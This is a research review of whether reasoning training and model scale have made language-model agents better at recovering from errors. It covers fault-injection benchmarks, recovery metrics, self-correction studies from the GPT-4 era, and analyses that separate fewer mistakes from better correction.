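# Have reasoning training and scale made language-model agents better at recovering from errors?

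## What counts as recovery from an error, and how is it measured?

Error recovery in a language-model agent means bringing a task to a sound end after something has gone wrong. An agent combines a large language model, a neural network that generates text, with software that lets the model act. The model writes a request to use a tool, such as a database, web service or command line, and the software carries out the request and returns the result as text. Agents that run on current models finish much longer tasks than agents that run on GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Because longer tasks give more opportunities for errors, better recovery could explain this gain, but so could making fewer mistakes in the first place. Much of the evidence on recovery comes from fault injection, a software-testing technique in which researchers deliberately place an error in the agent's work and check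 whether the task still comes out right.

### The agent loop

An agent works in a loop. The model reads the task and everything that has happened so far, may write some reasoning, calls a tool and reads the result. It repeats this until it gives a final answer or reaches a step limit. The full record of steps, tool calls and results on one task is called the trajectory.

Suppose a user asks for the total revenue in a sales database. The agent sends a query, and the database returns only half of the rows, with no warning. The agent adds them up correctly and answers that revenue across all rows is $32,000, when the true figure is $48,750. Someone who sees only the final answer has no reason to doubt it. Both revenue figures come from *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026), which calls such an outcome a fabrication, meaning a wrong or unsupported answer stated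 as fact.

### The stages of recovery

To recover here, the agent would first have to detect the error. It could ask the database how many rows the table holds and find that the number does not match what it received. It would then need to find the cause, since a cap on reply size calls for a different fix from a damaged table. Next, it would try to repair the error, perhaps by querying for the missing rows or by getting the total from another source, such as an exported file. If there is no way to get the total, the agent can still tell the user that half of the data was out of reach and that it cannot give a total.

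Researchers disagree about how to score that last outcome. Kaynar and colleagues classify it as "honest failure", separate from correct answers and fabrications. Sachin Gupta (2026) notes that stopping and reporting a refused permission may be appropriate, but *AgentFaultBench*, Gupta's test in which agents file reports on the software-project platform GitLab, still counts the run as a failed task. Other studies count a justified stop as a recovery.

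Detection is also hard to measure, because an agent can notice an error only if its trajectory contains evidence of it. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an airline tool that returns "success" for a flight change it never made. Checking the reservation afterwards would expose the error. One agent checks before telling the customer that the flight has changed, another checks after telling them, and a third never checks. All three may give the customer the same false news, but only the first has already seen evidence against it. *SSCBench* therefore records whether the contradicting evidence arrived before the agent first used the affected fact, after it, or never. It separately records whether the evidence was obtainable at all.

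*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) measures noticing, replanning, recovering and repeating separately. To measure noticing, a language model reads one tool call, its result and the agent's next message, and judges whether the agent treated the result as a problem. The judge isn't told whether there was a fault. It also reads fault-free runs to measure the rate of false alarms, since an agent that flagged every result would otherwise score well. The measure of replanning is cruder. It counts any next action that differs, in tool or arguments, from the action that met the fault. An agent that repeats a call exactly after a timeout, which may be the right move, therefore scores as not replanning, while one that accepts a wrong number and moves on to its next step scores as replanning. None of the measures tests whether the agent found the cause of the fault.

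Trying to fix an error can also do damage. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that renews a subscription for $1,200. The payment service takes the money, but the confirmation gets lost on the network and the agent sees only a timeout. If it retries, it charges the customer twice. A grader that checks only whether the subscription was renewed would pass this run, so *UndoBench* also counts duplicate and missing effects.

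### Where researchers plant faults, and of what kind

Most experiments introduce the fault in a tool's result. Software between the agent and the tool intercepts a call and returns an altered reply, an error message, or nothing. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) applies terms from dependability engineering to agents. A failure is a departure from the behaviour a client expects, and a fault is its cause. A tool's failure is therefore an external fault from the agent's side.

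An experimenter can also plant an error that looks like the model's own work. One way is to edit the record of earlier turns, for example by inserting a wrong subtotal that the agent appears to have computed ten steps ago, and have the agent carry on from there. Another is to write a false step into the model's reasoning halfway through a calculation and let the model continue the text.

Papers call a planted error of this sort "off-policy" and a mistake that the model made itself "on-policy". With planted errors, every model gets the same mistake at the same point, and the experimenter knows the right answer. But planted errors may be unrepresentative. They can stand out because the model would never have made them, whereas a real mistake often comes from a misunderstanding that the model still has when it checks its work. Recovering well from planted errors therefore does not by itself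 show that a model recovers well from its own. Tool faults are a slightly different case. In the sales example, the database returns the wrong rows, and the agent makes an error of its own when it reports the sum as complete.

Faults differ in how visible they are. An explicit fault announces itself, while a silent fault (some papers say "implicit") produces a result that looks valid but is wrong or incomplete. *OccuBench* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, gives timeouts and the web error code 500 as explicit faults, and truncated data and missing fields as silent ones. Faults also differ in how long they last: a retry can clear a transient fault, and no retry will clear a permanent one. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, cross the two distinctions in a benchmark named ToolMaze, because each combination calls for something different from the agent:

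- After an explicit, transient fault, such as a network timeout, trying again is enough.
- An explicit, permanent fault, such as a tool that has gone for good, requires another tool or an honest stop.
- When a fault is silent and transient, a second call would return the right value, but the agent has no error message to prompt one. It would have to find the value itself suspicious, as with a negative stock count.
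- A silent, permanent fault requires that suspicion and another route as well.

The truncated sales table is the last kind of fault if the same query always returns the same half. Iannillo and colleagues add intermittent faults, which come and go in bursts.

Faults with the same name can be harder to recover from in one study than in another. In Kaynar and colleagues' tests, each retry after a timeout has a 50% chance of working. In Kraishan's tests, each fault occurs only once, so a single retry clears a timeout.

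### Three measures of recovery

The simplest measure is success under faults, the share of tasks that an agent completes when researchers inject errors. It is close to what a user cares about, but it mixes two abilities. An agent that cannot total sales from an intact database will also fail with a broken one, and nobody learns anything about its recovery. Sah and colleagues write the mixture out with the law of total probability, where "able" means that the agent completes the task when nothing goes wrong:

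P(success | fault) = P(success | fault, able) × P(able) + P(success | fault, not able) × P(not able)

A newer model can raise the left-hand side by raising P(able) alone. The measured value also depends on what the grader accepts as success. In AgentFaultBench, the prompt supplies the text the agent has to file, so an agent can produce the right files without reading its sources or verifying anything. Gupta separately scores whether the agent reached the correct final state and whether it followed the full procedure.

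A second measure divides the success rate under faults by the clean success rate, the share of tasks the agent completes with no fault. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines fault robustness this way and caps it at 1. The ratio adjusts for general ability, but it can make a weak agent look better than a stronger one. Suppose agent A completes 50 of 100 tasks without faults and 40 with them, a ratio of 0.80, while agent B completes 90 and 63, a ratio of 0.70. A has the higher ratio even though B completes more tasks when faults are present. If A called the faulty tool in only 60 of its 100 runs with faults, and B called it in all 100, some of A's apparent robustness would come from runs in which it never encountered the fault.

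This happens in practice because agents choose their own tool calls. An agent may avoid the faulty tool or answer from memory. Iannillo and colleagues describe a model that worked out unit conversions without calling the conversion tool. A fault can also fire without changing anything, for instance when software that drops half the rows is applied to a result with only one row.

A recovery rate is the share of runs that met the fault in which the agent dealt with it correctly. If A handled the fault correctly in 30 of its 60 exposed runs and B in 65 of 100, B leads again, with 65% against 50%. This measure is closest to the ordinary meaning of recovery, but "met the fault" and "dealt with it" have no settled definition. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026), for example, checks whether the agent later got a successful reply from each type of tool that returned an injected error. A run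 with no such error scores 1, the maximum, so an agent that hardly uses its tools looks perfectly robust. The score also leaves out silent faults, which *Claw-Eval* grades as part of the task itself.

| Study | What enters the count | What counts as recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Kaynar and colleagues | every run with a planned fault, even if the fault never fired | a final answer that matches the known truth |
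| Kraishan | runs in which the fault fired | the same end state as in the same model's clean run |
| Zhu and colleagues | runs that met the fault | a retry, a detour or a justified stop, whatever the final result |
| Ye and colleagues | types of tool that returned an injected error | a later successful reply from that type of tool |
| Sah and colleagues | runs whose fault-free twin succeeded | the goal met, with no effect missing or duplicated |

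The last two columns can change a result considerably. Kraishan's definition needs a correction for chance, because two clean runs of one model on the same task can end in different states. The fair comparison is with how often clean runs agree with each other. The definition of Sah and colleagues gives no value for a task that the agent never completes in a clean run. It also tests stronger models on harder tasks, because they can complete more of those tasks in clean runs. When comparing two models, Sah and colleagues use only tasks on which both have enough clean successes.

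None of these rates measures effort. Zhu and colleagues add a recovery cost, which compares the number of tool calls an agent made after the fault with the fewest it needed. An agent that finishes in four calls when two would have been enough scores 0.5, and one that fails scores 1.

### Reasoning training, thinking mode and scale

A language model first learns from a very large body of text, and post-training then shapes how it responds. Reasoning training is a form of post-training that mainly uses reinforcement learning on tasks whose outcomes a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers or code that has to pass tests. The model writes many attempts, each with long reasoning, and training makes the kinds of attempt that succeed more likely. The simplest version grades only the outcome, so it strengthens whatever habits lead to right answers, which may include rereading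 a step or starting over.

When thinking mode is on, a model writes extended reasoning before it answers or calls a tool. It can be turned off in some models, but that does not undo reasoning training, which has already changed the model's weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network. Scale here means how many of these numbers, also called parameters, a model has. This count can be ambiguous. For example, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, one of the models in ToolMaze, has 397 billion parameters but uses about 17 billion of them for any one piece of text.

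Comparing a 2023 model with a 2026 model changes all of this at once. The newer model usually has reasoning training and a thinking mode, may be larger or smaller (many companies do not publish the size), and has also had better data, more practice with tools and better software around it. Comparisons within one model family hold more of this constant. Iannillo and colleagues run gpt-oss, OpenAI's freely downloadable model family, at 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. Kraishan pairs reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts, but the pairs test different things. Comparing Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without thinking tests the setting, while comparing DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3 is closer to a test of the training.

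### Three explanations for the gains

If newer agents succeed more often on long tasks, one explanation is self-verification, in which they check results against evidence and change course when a check fails. Another is exploration, in which they try further calls and paths until something works, whether or not they have identified the error. An agent could reach the right sales total this way without learning that its first query returned incomplete data. The third is that newer agents make fewer errors in the first place, so they would succeed more often even if they were no better than earlier agents at recovering from them.

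## What changed between GPT-4-era agents and reasoning models?

Experiments on GPT-4 and its contemporaries found that self-verification rarely worked. When models had to check their own reasoning, they often missed the error or replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Agents built on later models seem to get stuck less often, but few studies compare the generations directly, and none of those rules out other explanations.

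### Checking answers without outside help

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested "intrinsic self-correction", in which a model tries to improve its answer without outside feedback on whether it was right. The model answered a question, wrote feedback on its answer, then used that feedback to answer again. On 200 grade-school maths problems from the GSM8K dataset, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review and to 89.0% after two. Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 fell from 62.0% to 36.5% over two rounds. GPT-3.5 lost only about a point on GSM8K, but its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round.

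Huang and colleagues found that earlier studies had reported gains from the same kind of review because the experimenters compared each answer with the correct one and stopped the review as soon as the two matched. Under that rule, GPT-4 rose from 95.5% to 97.5% on GSM8K, and GPT-3.5 from 75.9% to 84.3%. Stopping at a match kept the models from changing right answers to wrong ones, which they tended to do when they reviewed without this check. Without it, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to about three quarters of the GSM8K problems, and when it changed one, it was more likely to turn a right answer wrong than a wrong answer right.

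The size of the loss depended on the model and the wording of the review prompt. With the least harmful prompt, GPT-4 Turbo scored 91.5% before review and 91.0% after, a difference of one problem in 200, which is closer to no benefit than to harm.

The same study compared mutual criticism with repeated attempts on GSM8K problems. GPT-3.5 scored 76.7% with a single answer. Three copies that debated each other's solutions reached 83.0% after nine responses in total, while a majority vote over nine independent answers reached 88.2%. Extra attempts therefore helped more than mutual criticism, although voting doesn't require the model to find errors.

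A model may fail to correct itself because it cannot find its mistake or because it cannot fix it. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) tested the two abilities separately. Its dataset contains 2,186 step-by-step solutions that PaLM 2, a Google model, wrote for five kinds of puzzle, such as sorting words alphabetically. Human annotators marked the first wrong step for four of these kinds, with almost perfect agreement, and a program did most of the marking for the fifth. Five models then had to identify that step or say that there was none. GPT-4 did best, with an overall accuracy of 52.87%.

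Scores varied widely between tasks. When GPT-4 reasoned about each step before judging it, it scored 90.67% on puzzles about tracking shuffled objects but 10.33% on logical deduction. The models also became worse at recognising solutions that had no mistake as they made more and longer judgements per solution.

To test repair, Tyen and colleagues used the known location of the first mistake to remove that step and everything after it. PaLM 2 then wrote a different step and continued from there. As a control, they restarted other attempts from a randomly chosen step. The table shows the share of originally wrong answers that became right.

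| Puzzle | Restart at the true mistake | Restart at a random step |
|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 23.5% | 11.8% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 43.9% | 20.4% |
| Logical deduction | 36.9% | 21.6% |
| Multistep arithmetic | 18.0% | 10.6% |
| Matching brackets | 18.1% | 5.2% |

Tyen and colleagues conclude that finding mistakes is the main bottleneck and that models' ability to correct them is robust. Their evidence is stronger for the first claim. Telling the model where the mistake was helped in every puzzle, but more than half of the wrong answers stayed wrong. Restarting from a random point achieved between 29% and 59% of the same gain, partly because some restarts landed on the actual mistake by chance and partly because a second attempt can succeed anyway. The correction test also covered only PaLM 2. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that later models still have difficulty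 finding errors, even when they can read a reference solution.

### When the tool was wrong

Tools give an agent evidence from outside the model, but that evidence can be false. In *Tools Fail*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) gave five models the output of a broken calculator. They generated 300 expressions such as 9 × (20 + 7) and altered each correct result by changing a digit, the order of magnitude or the sign. The models saw each expression and its false result in a single prompt, with no error message, and had to give the answer.

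Using step-by-step reasoning and worked examples, GPT-3.5 solved 85.3% of the problems without a calculator, but it solved only 22.7% with the broken one. GPT-4 fell from 89.7% to 76.0%, and Gemini 1.5 from 90.3% to 83.7%. A model could have matched its original score by ignoring the calculator, so the drop reflects how readily each model copied a false result, often with an invented justification.

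The stronger models could detect many of these errors when asked to. Sun and colleagues mixed the 300 false results with 300 correct ones and asked the models only to accept or reject each. GPT-4 judged 92% correctly without any warning that the tool might fail. In the original task, a short warning that the tool could be wrong, with a request to verify its output, raised accuracy by up to 30%. The models therefore failed partly because they did not check the output unprompted, which later training could change without improving a model's arithmetic. The models could not call the calculator again or choose another tool, so the experiment tests whether they notice a fault but provides little evidence about the later stages of recovery.

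Evidence on GPT-4-era agents that could act on a fault is weaker. *Beyond Success Rate* (Lewandowska, 2026), a workshop paper, gave each tool call a 30% chance of returning a fault in two established task sets, one built on web services and the other on simulated websites. GPT-4 Turbo completed 84.5% of tasks without faults and 68.9% with them. It recovered from 59.4% of the faults, though recovery could mean identifying the fault and taking a plausible next step. The recovery rate was 65.8% for explicit errors such as timeouts, 52.1% for malformed or implausible results, and 43.5% when a tool permanently disappeared or changed how it worked. Two open models with 7 billion parameters, Gorilla and ToolLLaMA, recovered from 28.1% and 35.7% of faults, respectively.

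These numbers deserve little weight on their own. Lewandowska gives no margins of error, and her breakdown of failure modes does not fit the headline result. It lists six kinds of failure as percentages of all injected faults, and these add up to 100%, even though GPT-4 Turbo supposedly recovered from 59.4% of the faults.

*ReliabilityBench* (Aayush Gupta, 2025), a second test of non-reasoning models, found higher recovery rates. It tested agents built on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash on 20 short tasks, such as booking the cheapest flight. Agents using ReAct, which alternates reasoning with tool calls, recovered from 38 of 47 faults (80.9%). Agents using Reflexion, which adds a written reflection after a failure, recovered from 35 of 52 (67.3%). With so few faults, the difference could be chance, but the result doesn't support the idea that telling a model to reflect makes it recover better.

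Aayush Gupta also tested each type of fault alone. Agents passed 79 of 80 runs with only timeouts and 75 of 80 in which a service refused calls because it had received too many. Some agents gave up after a refused call instead of waiting and retrying. Models without reasoning training thus already recovered often from simple, announced faults, at least on tasks they almost always completed anyway.

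### Failed runs of GPT-4 and o1

The clearest sign of a change between generations comes from METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI agents. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) estimates the length of tasks that agents can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person needs. This length doubled about every seven months between 2019 and early 2025. Kwa and colleagues name a greater ability to adapt to mistakes as one of the main causes, along with greater reliability, better logical reasoning and better tool use.

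Their evidence includes a sample of failed runs, which they labelled by hand with one label each. The sample contains 31 runs by an agent built on a November 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by an agent built on o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model.

| Reason for failure | GPT-4 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Poor planning or choice of tools | 4 | 6 |
| Wrong mental arithmetic or reasoning | 6 | 7 |
| Premature abandonment | 8 | 16 |
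| Repeating failed actions | 12 | 2 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 31 | 32 |

An agent that repeats failed actions might run a command, get an error and run the same command again and again. Such loops were a familiar problem at the time, and *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) lists them among the conditions for ending a run. They account for 12 of the 31 GPT-4 failures but only 2 of the 32 o1 failures. The samples are small, but chance alone would produce a gap this wide only about twice in a thousand comparisons, by Fisher's exact test.

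Premature abandonment, by contrast, rose from 8 runs with GPT-4 to 16 with o1. This label covers agents that stopped midway with a nonsensical answer and agents that submitted a solution without checking it. Half of o1's failures have this label, so the counts are not evidence that o1 verified its work more often than GPT-4 did. They are more consistent with o1 exploring more, since it was less likely to fail by trying the same thing again.

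The counts cover only failed runs, so they don't measure how often either agent recovered. o1 completed more tasks, which left harder ones among its failures. If o1 made no mistakes on the tasks where GPT-4 got stuck in loops, those loops would be missing from its failed runs even if it were no better at getting out of one.

The two agents also ran on different software, because o1 seemed to METR to struggle with tools and with responding to feedback. The GPT-4 agent wrote one command at a time, and the software executed it. The o1 agent first wrote a plan, then three commands that followed the plan and three that ignored it. It scored each of the six twice, and the software executed the command with the highest average. Generating alternatives may reduce repetition with any model, so part of the improvement in the table may come from the software.

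Kwa and colleagues, who read individual transcripts, suggest that agents began recovering better from errors with GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, several months before its reasoning model o1. In one debugging task, GPT-4 Turbo misplaced a backslash and gave up after many attempts to fix the resulting error. On the same task, the later version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not a reasoning model either, inserted code in the wrong place and made several failed edits before switching methods and rewriting the whole file. If this dating is right, reasoning training cannot fully explain why agents get stuck less.

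All the models in that study still did poorly when they got no sign they were wrong. The task description pointed agents to a web service's documentation, but they guessed the service's addresses and opened the documentation only after an error. Two of the hardest tasks for their length asked the agent to work out a hidden function when each test of a guess was costly. So the improvement METR describes is mostly in recovering from visible failures.

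Newer agents still get stuck in loops. *iOSWorld* (2026), a test of agents that operate a phone, automatically flagged runs with three or more nearly identical actions in a row. In one setting, this rule flagged 60 of the 119 failures of one of Alibaba's Qwen models. GPT-5.4 sometimes stopped too early instead. On one task, it correctly found the fare for a ride but stopped without pressing the button to request the ride.

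### Two years of releases and one shared architecture

A fairer comparison would give older and newer models the same tests. Rabanser and colleagues did this for models released over 24 months and found only small improvements in overall reliability. Their measure of reliability covers consistency across repeated runs and coping with reworded instructions, as well as surviving faults. Reasoning models were generally more reliable than their non-reasoning counterparts, but they gained less in reliability than in accuracy.

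Fault robustness, the success rate under faults divided by the clean success rate, was near its maximum for most of the models, which leaves newer models little room to score higher. The ratio alone doesn't show whether older models already recovered well or the faults were easy to survive. GPT-4 Turbo's fault robustness was 0.82 in Lewandowska's tests, where almost a third of tool calls failed. Rabanser and colleagues point out that their tests cover only some of the disturbances agents face in practice.

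DeepSeek V3 and V3.1 share an architecture, so network size cannot explain a difference between them. *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025) finds that V3.1 does significantly better on tasks such as retrieving text and analysing data files, and credits post-training aimed at agent work. It also attributes V3.1's advantage to recognising and correcting errors rather than avoiding them.

That attribution doesn't show that recovery explains the gain from V3 to V3.1, because it comes from reading transcripts and contrasts V3.1 with Granite 4 Small, a different model that often failed to recover. The same analysis reports that V3.1 succeeded in every trial of several tasks by following the best sequence of steps, which sounds more like making few errors than recovering from them. Training a model for agent work is also not the same as reasoning training, though a developer may do both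 at once.

None of these comparisons between generations includes the new models of autumn 2026, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4, so they cannot show how well those models recover from injected faults. *OptionWorld* (2026) tests recent systems as long-term personal assistants, but without planting faults. Six systems each attempted the same tasks in three separate runs, and 64.8% of the failures came from tasks that the same system failed all three times, so starting again often didn't help. Persistence within a run sometimes did. On a care-allowance task, one system, Fable, followed up an unanswered request for authorisation and completed the task, while Qwen's attempts stalled after its requests were rejected. On other tasks the contrast was reversed.

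### Why the results do not form a trend line

GPT-4 Turbo recovered from 59.4% of faults in Lewandowska's tests, while Aayush Gupta's ReAct agents, running on newer models, recovered from 80.9%. These rates aren't directly comparable, because Lewandowska's faults included tools that had become permanently unavailable, while Gupta counted only explicit error messages. Counting only Lewandowska's explicit errors raises GPT-4 Turbo's rate to 65.8% and narrows the gap from 21.5 to 15.1 percentage points. Gupta's tests also had a lower rate of faults, different tasks and another definition of recovery, so the remaining gap can't be attributed to the newer models alone.

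Kraishan likewise warns that his numbers are not directly comparable with those of earlier fault-injection studies, because the tasks, faults and definitions of the outcome differ. Even within one experiment, the same run can count as a success or a failure depending on the outcome measured. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) injects faults modelled on real production incidents. Corrupted values spread to later steps in roughly one in five of the runs where the experimenters could trace them, yet about two thirds of those affected runs still passed the task-completion test.

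The older experiments are even harder to compare because they measured different things. Huang and colleagues tested whether models improved their answers by reviewing them, Tyen and colleagues whether a model could identify a faulty step, and Sun and colleagues whether it copied a false result from a single prompt. None measured how often an agent recovers from errors. Time horizons do form a series across models, but they reflect everything that helps an agent finish a task, including making fewer errors at each step, as well as recovery. The tool-failure experiments of 2026 come closer to a usable comparison because they give several models the same faults.

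## How much of the gain is simply fewer errors?

It is hard to tell how much of the gain on long tasks comes from agents making fewer errors. Two studies separate errors from corrections, but neither tested agents on long tasks. In the first, models trained with an image-zooming tool improved mostly at answering without it. Training also reduced the number of errors the tool caused more than it increased the number the tool corrected. In the second, thinking models did better on written problems partly because they made fewer errors and partly because they more often reached the right answer despite an error.

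### How small gains in accuracy lengthen tasks

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, work out how the length of task a model can complete depends on its accuracy at a single step. They make two simplifying assumptions. The model has the same chance p of getting each step right, whatever happened before, and it never corrects itself, so one error fails the whole task. The chance of completing H steps is then p^H. Setting this equal to a chosen success rate s and solving for H gives the horizon:

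H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For a success rate of one half, a model that gets 98% of steps right has a horizon of about 34 steps. At 99% the horizon is about 69 steps, and at 99.9% it is about 693. When step accuracy is close to 100%, halving the error rate roughly doubles the horizon. A test of single steps would show accuracy rising by less than two percentage points between the first model and the last, even though the horizon grew twentyfold.

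Sinha and colleagues point out that METR's time horizons could keep doubling steadily even if each doubling needed a smaller improvement in step accuracy than the one before. For example, raising step accuracy from 98% to 99.75% would make the horizon about eight times longer, even if the model never recovered from an error. METR measures length in human working time rather than in steps, so the formula shows only that fewer errors could have been enough to produce the gain.

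Sinha and colleagues also tested models on a task that needs no planning. Each model received a dictionary assigning numbers to 100 common words, then got one word per turn and had to keep a running total without writing any reasoning. All but the two smallest models got the first step right almost every time, but even the best, the 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3, completed 15 turns without a mistake in fewer than half of its runs. Larger models went more turns without a mistake than smaller ones in the same family. Because the measure counts a run as failed after any mistake, this advantage came from making fewer errors, not from correcting them.

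Models in the test also became less accurate as the runs went on, contrary to the assumption of constant accuracy. This was partly because of self-conditioning, their tendency to make more mistakes when their record already contains some. A horizon calculated from accuracy on the first few steps will therefore be too long.

In another version of the task, models received many words at once and had to give only the final total. Without step-by-step reasoning, the non-thinking models, including DeepSeek-V3, could not handle more than six words. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, could handle over 100, and GPT-5 reached 2,176 while getting at least 80% of the totals right. By the formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one uncorrected error per 9,750 steps. But a thinking model can correct errors in its reasoning before it answers, so this figure doesn't separate the errors GPT-5 avoided from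 those it fixed.

### Separating the two in a 50-step task

A small extension of the formula shows why it is so hard to tell these apart. Let r be the probability that an agent recovers from an error. A step now ruins the task only if the agent makes an error and fails to recover, so the task survives each step with probability

q = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − r)

and q takes the place of p in the horizon formula. This is an illustration, not a model that anyone has fitted to real agents. It treats recovery as complete and free, whereas real recovery takes extra steps and can leave damage behind.

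Consider three agents on a task of 50 steps:

| Agent | Step accuracy p | Recovery r | Success without a fault | Success after one injected fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.98 | 0 | 36% | 0% |
| Half as many errors | 0.99 | 0 | 61% | 0% |
| Recovers from half its errors | 0.98 | 0.5 | 61% | 31% |

The two improved agents have the same q, 0.99, so they succeed equally often on ordinary tasks of any length. When a fault is injected, the agent that never recovers always fails. The other recovers half of the time and then gets through the remaining 49 steps with a probability of 0.61, so it succeeds 31% of the time. METR's time horizons come from ordinary runs, so they can't be used to tell such agents apart.

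Rabanser and colleagues divide an agent's success rate with the fault by its success rate without it. Here, that ratio is 0 for one agent and about 0.5 for the other, which matches the agents' recovery probabilities. The match will be less exact in real experiments, because planted faults can differ from an agent's own errors.

Recovery also has less effect on ordinary scores as errors become rarer. At a step accuracy of 99.9%, an agent that never recovers from errors completes 95% of 50-step tasks, and one that recovers from half of them completes 98%. If a new model rarely makes mistakes, its score on a test of this length would barely show whether it is much better or worse at recovery than its predecessor.

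### What training with a zoom tool improved

In *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separately measured how much training reduced errors and how much it improved correction. They used reinforcement learning on two models that read images, Qwen2.5-VL with 7 billion parameters and Qwen3-VL with 8 billion. Most of the questions were about high-resolution pictures, and the models could call a tool to crop and enlarge part of a picture. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was right. Only Qwen3-VL had practised with this tool before the experiment.

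Ma and colleagues ran each model on six benchmarks at regular points in training, both with and without the tool. Most of the improvement also appeared without the tool. Changes in the tool's effect made up 30% of the total change for Qwen2.5-VL and 22% for Qwen3-VL, counting both increases and decreases. For Qwen3-VL, the tool's advantage shrank because the model's scores improved faster without the tool than with it.

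A control experiment repeated the training without the tool. When tested without the tool, Qwen2.5-VL scored 64.4% accuracy after this training and 63.6% after training with the tool. Qwen3-VL scored 67.8% and 68.1%, respectively. Practice with the tool therefore added almost nothing to what the models could do unaided.

To see what the tool did contribute, Ma and colleagues split the difference between the two scores into a gain and a harm:

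accuracy with tool − accuracy without tool = P(wrong without) × P(right with | wrong without) − P(right without) × P(wrong with | right without)

The first product is the share of questions that the model gets right only when the tool is available, and the second is the share it gets wrong only when the tool is available. Each share is then split by whether the model called the tool, because the tool's description in the prompt can change an answer even if the model never calls the tool.

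The harm fell steadily in both models. Qwen2.5-VL mainly became less prone to errors in runs where it had the tool but didn't call it, and Qwen3-VL made fewer errors after calling it. The gain from calling the tool rose early in training and then levelled off for Qwen2.5-VL, but declined throughout for Qwen3-VL. Using the tool to correct an otherwise wrong answer is the closest thing to recovery in this experiment, and it accounted for little of the progress.

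Many of the remaining failures came from not using the cropping tool. Ma and colleagues examined 370 questions from three benchmarks that Qwen2.5-VL got wrong without the tool at both the start and the end of training. At the end of training, it also got them wrong with the tool available, and it called the tool on only 99 of them. Two of the researchers read a sample of 100 questions on which the model didn't call the tool and judged that it should have in 82. Of the 99 questions on which it did call the tool, it cropped the wrong area in 52. In another 37, the crop contained enough evidence, but the model still answered wrongly.

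Giving Qwen2.5-VL a small bonus for right answers that involved a tool call did not solve this. The model called the tool more often, which increased both the corrections and the harm.

### Why the remaining failures get harder

The correction rate could stay flat even if the model were getting better at correcting errors. During training, the model learns to answer the easier questions unaided, so the ones it still fails are increasingly difficult. Ma and colleagues call this a moving failure set.

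Suppose a model fails 100 questions without the tool, 60 of them easy and 40 hard. With the tool, it corrects half of the easy ones and a tenth of the hard ones, or 34 in total. Training then teaches the model to answer all the easy questions without the tool. It still fails the 40 hard ones, and still corrects 4 of them with the tool. Its correction rate has dropped from 34% to 10%, although it uses the tool as well as before.

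Ma and colleagues therefore also tracked the questions that each model failed at the start of training. On this fixed set, the success rate after a tool call rose substantially. But the fixed set has the opposite problem, because the rate can rise even if the model gets no better at using the tool. In the example, it would rise from 34% to 64% if the model kept calling the tool, since the model would now get the 60 easy questions right with or without the tool.

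A third set contained the questions that a model failed without the tool both at the start of training and when tested. Success after a tool call improved little on these questions. But this set also shrinks during training and probably becomes harder, so a flat success rate could hide some improvement. A fairer test would take the questions the model still fails without the tool at the end of training, and compare how often it answered them correctly with the tool at the start and at the end.

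The evidence that harm fell is stronger. The set of questions a model can answer unaided also changes, but it grows to include harder ones, which should make tool-induced errors more likely. However, the study covers one tool and two fairly small models, and its questions concern a single image rather than a long task.

Newer agents may avoid the easy errors and make only those that are harder to recover from. Their recovery rate can then be lower than that of older agents, even if they have become better at recovering. Testing every model on the same injected faults avoids this problem.

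### Right answers that follow an error

In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026) compared thinking models with instruct models, which are trained to follow instructions but not to reason at length before answering. They collected 15,282 written solutions from 15 openly available models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. The models answered self-contained questions without tools, and none of the tasks were long. GPT-4o then read each solution alongside the correct answer and labelled any failures, such as an invalid inference or a misread question.

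Nyandwi and colleagues define the recovery rate as the share, among solutions with at least one labelled failure, that still end in the right answer. The models made these errors themselves, so the thinking and instruct models did not face the same ones. In each cell of the table, the first figure is for thinking models and the second is for instruct models.

| Benchmark | Solutions with a logical failure | Recovery rate | Accuracy |
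|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 28.6% / 29.1% | 40.8% / 17.8% | 81.4% / 74.3% |
| MMLU-Pro (specialist knowledge) | 51.1% / 41.4% | 16.8% / 6.3% | 51.4% / 51.5% |
| LogiQA2 (logical arguments) | 39.7% / 44.4% | 11.1% / 24.5% | 54.1% / 58.4% |
| VisualPuzzles (picture puzzles) | 77.6% / 72.7% | 23.0% / 8.4% | 36.5% / 29.7% |
| MathVista (maths with images) | 31.9% / 55.3% | 45.9% / 47.5% | 77.5% / 66.6% |
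| MMMU (knowledge with images) | 44.6% / 53.1% | 32.9% / 33.8% | 59.2% / 52.4% |

Thinking models seem to have gained on some benchmarks by recovering from errors more often and on others by making fewer. On MATH-500, they made logical errors about as often as instruct models but reached the right answer after a failure more than twice as often. On MathVista and MMMU, recovery rates were almost equal, and thinking models did better because they failed less often. On MMLU-Pro, they recovered more often but also made more errors, so accuracy didn't change.

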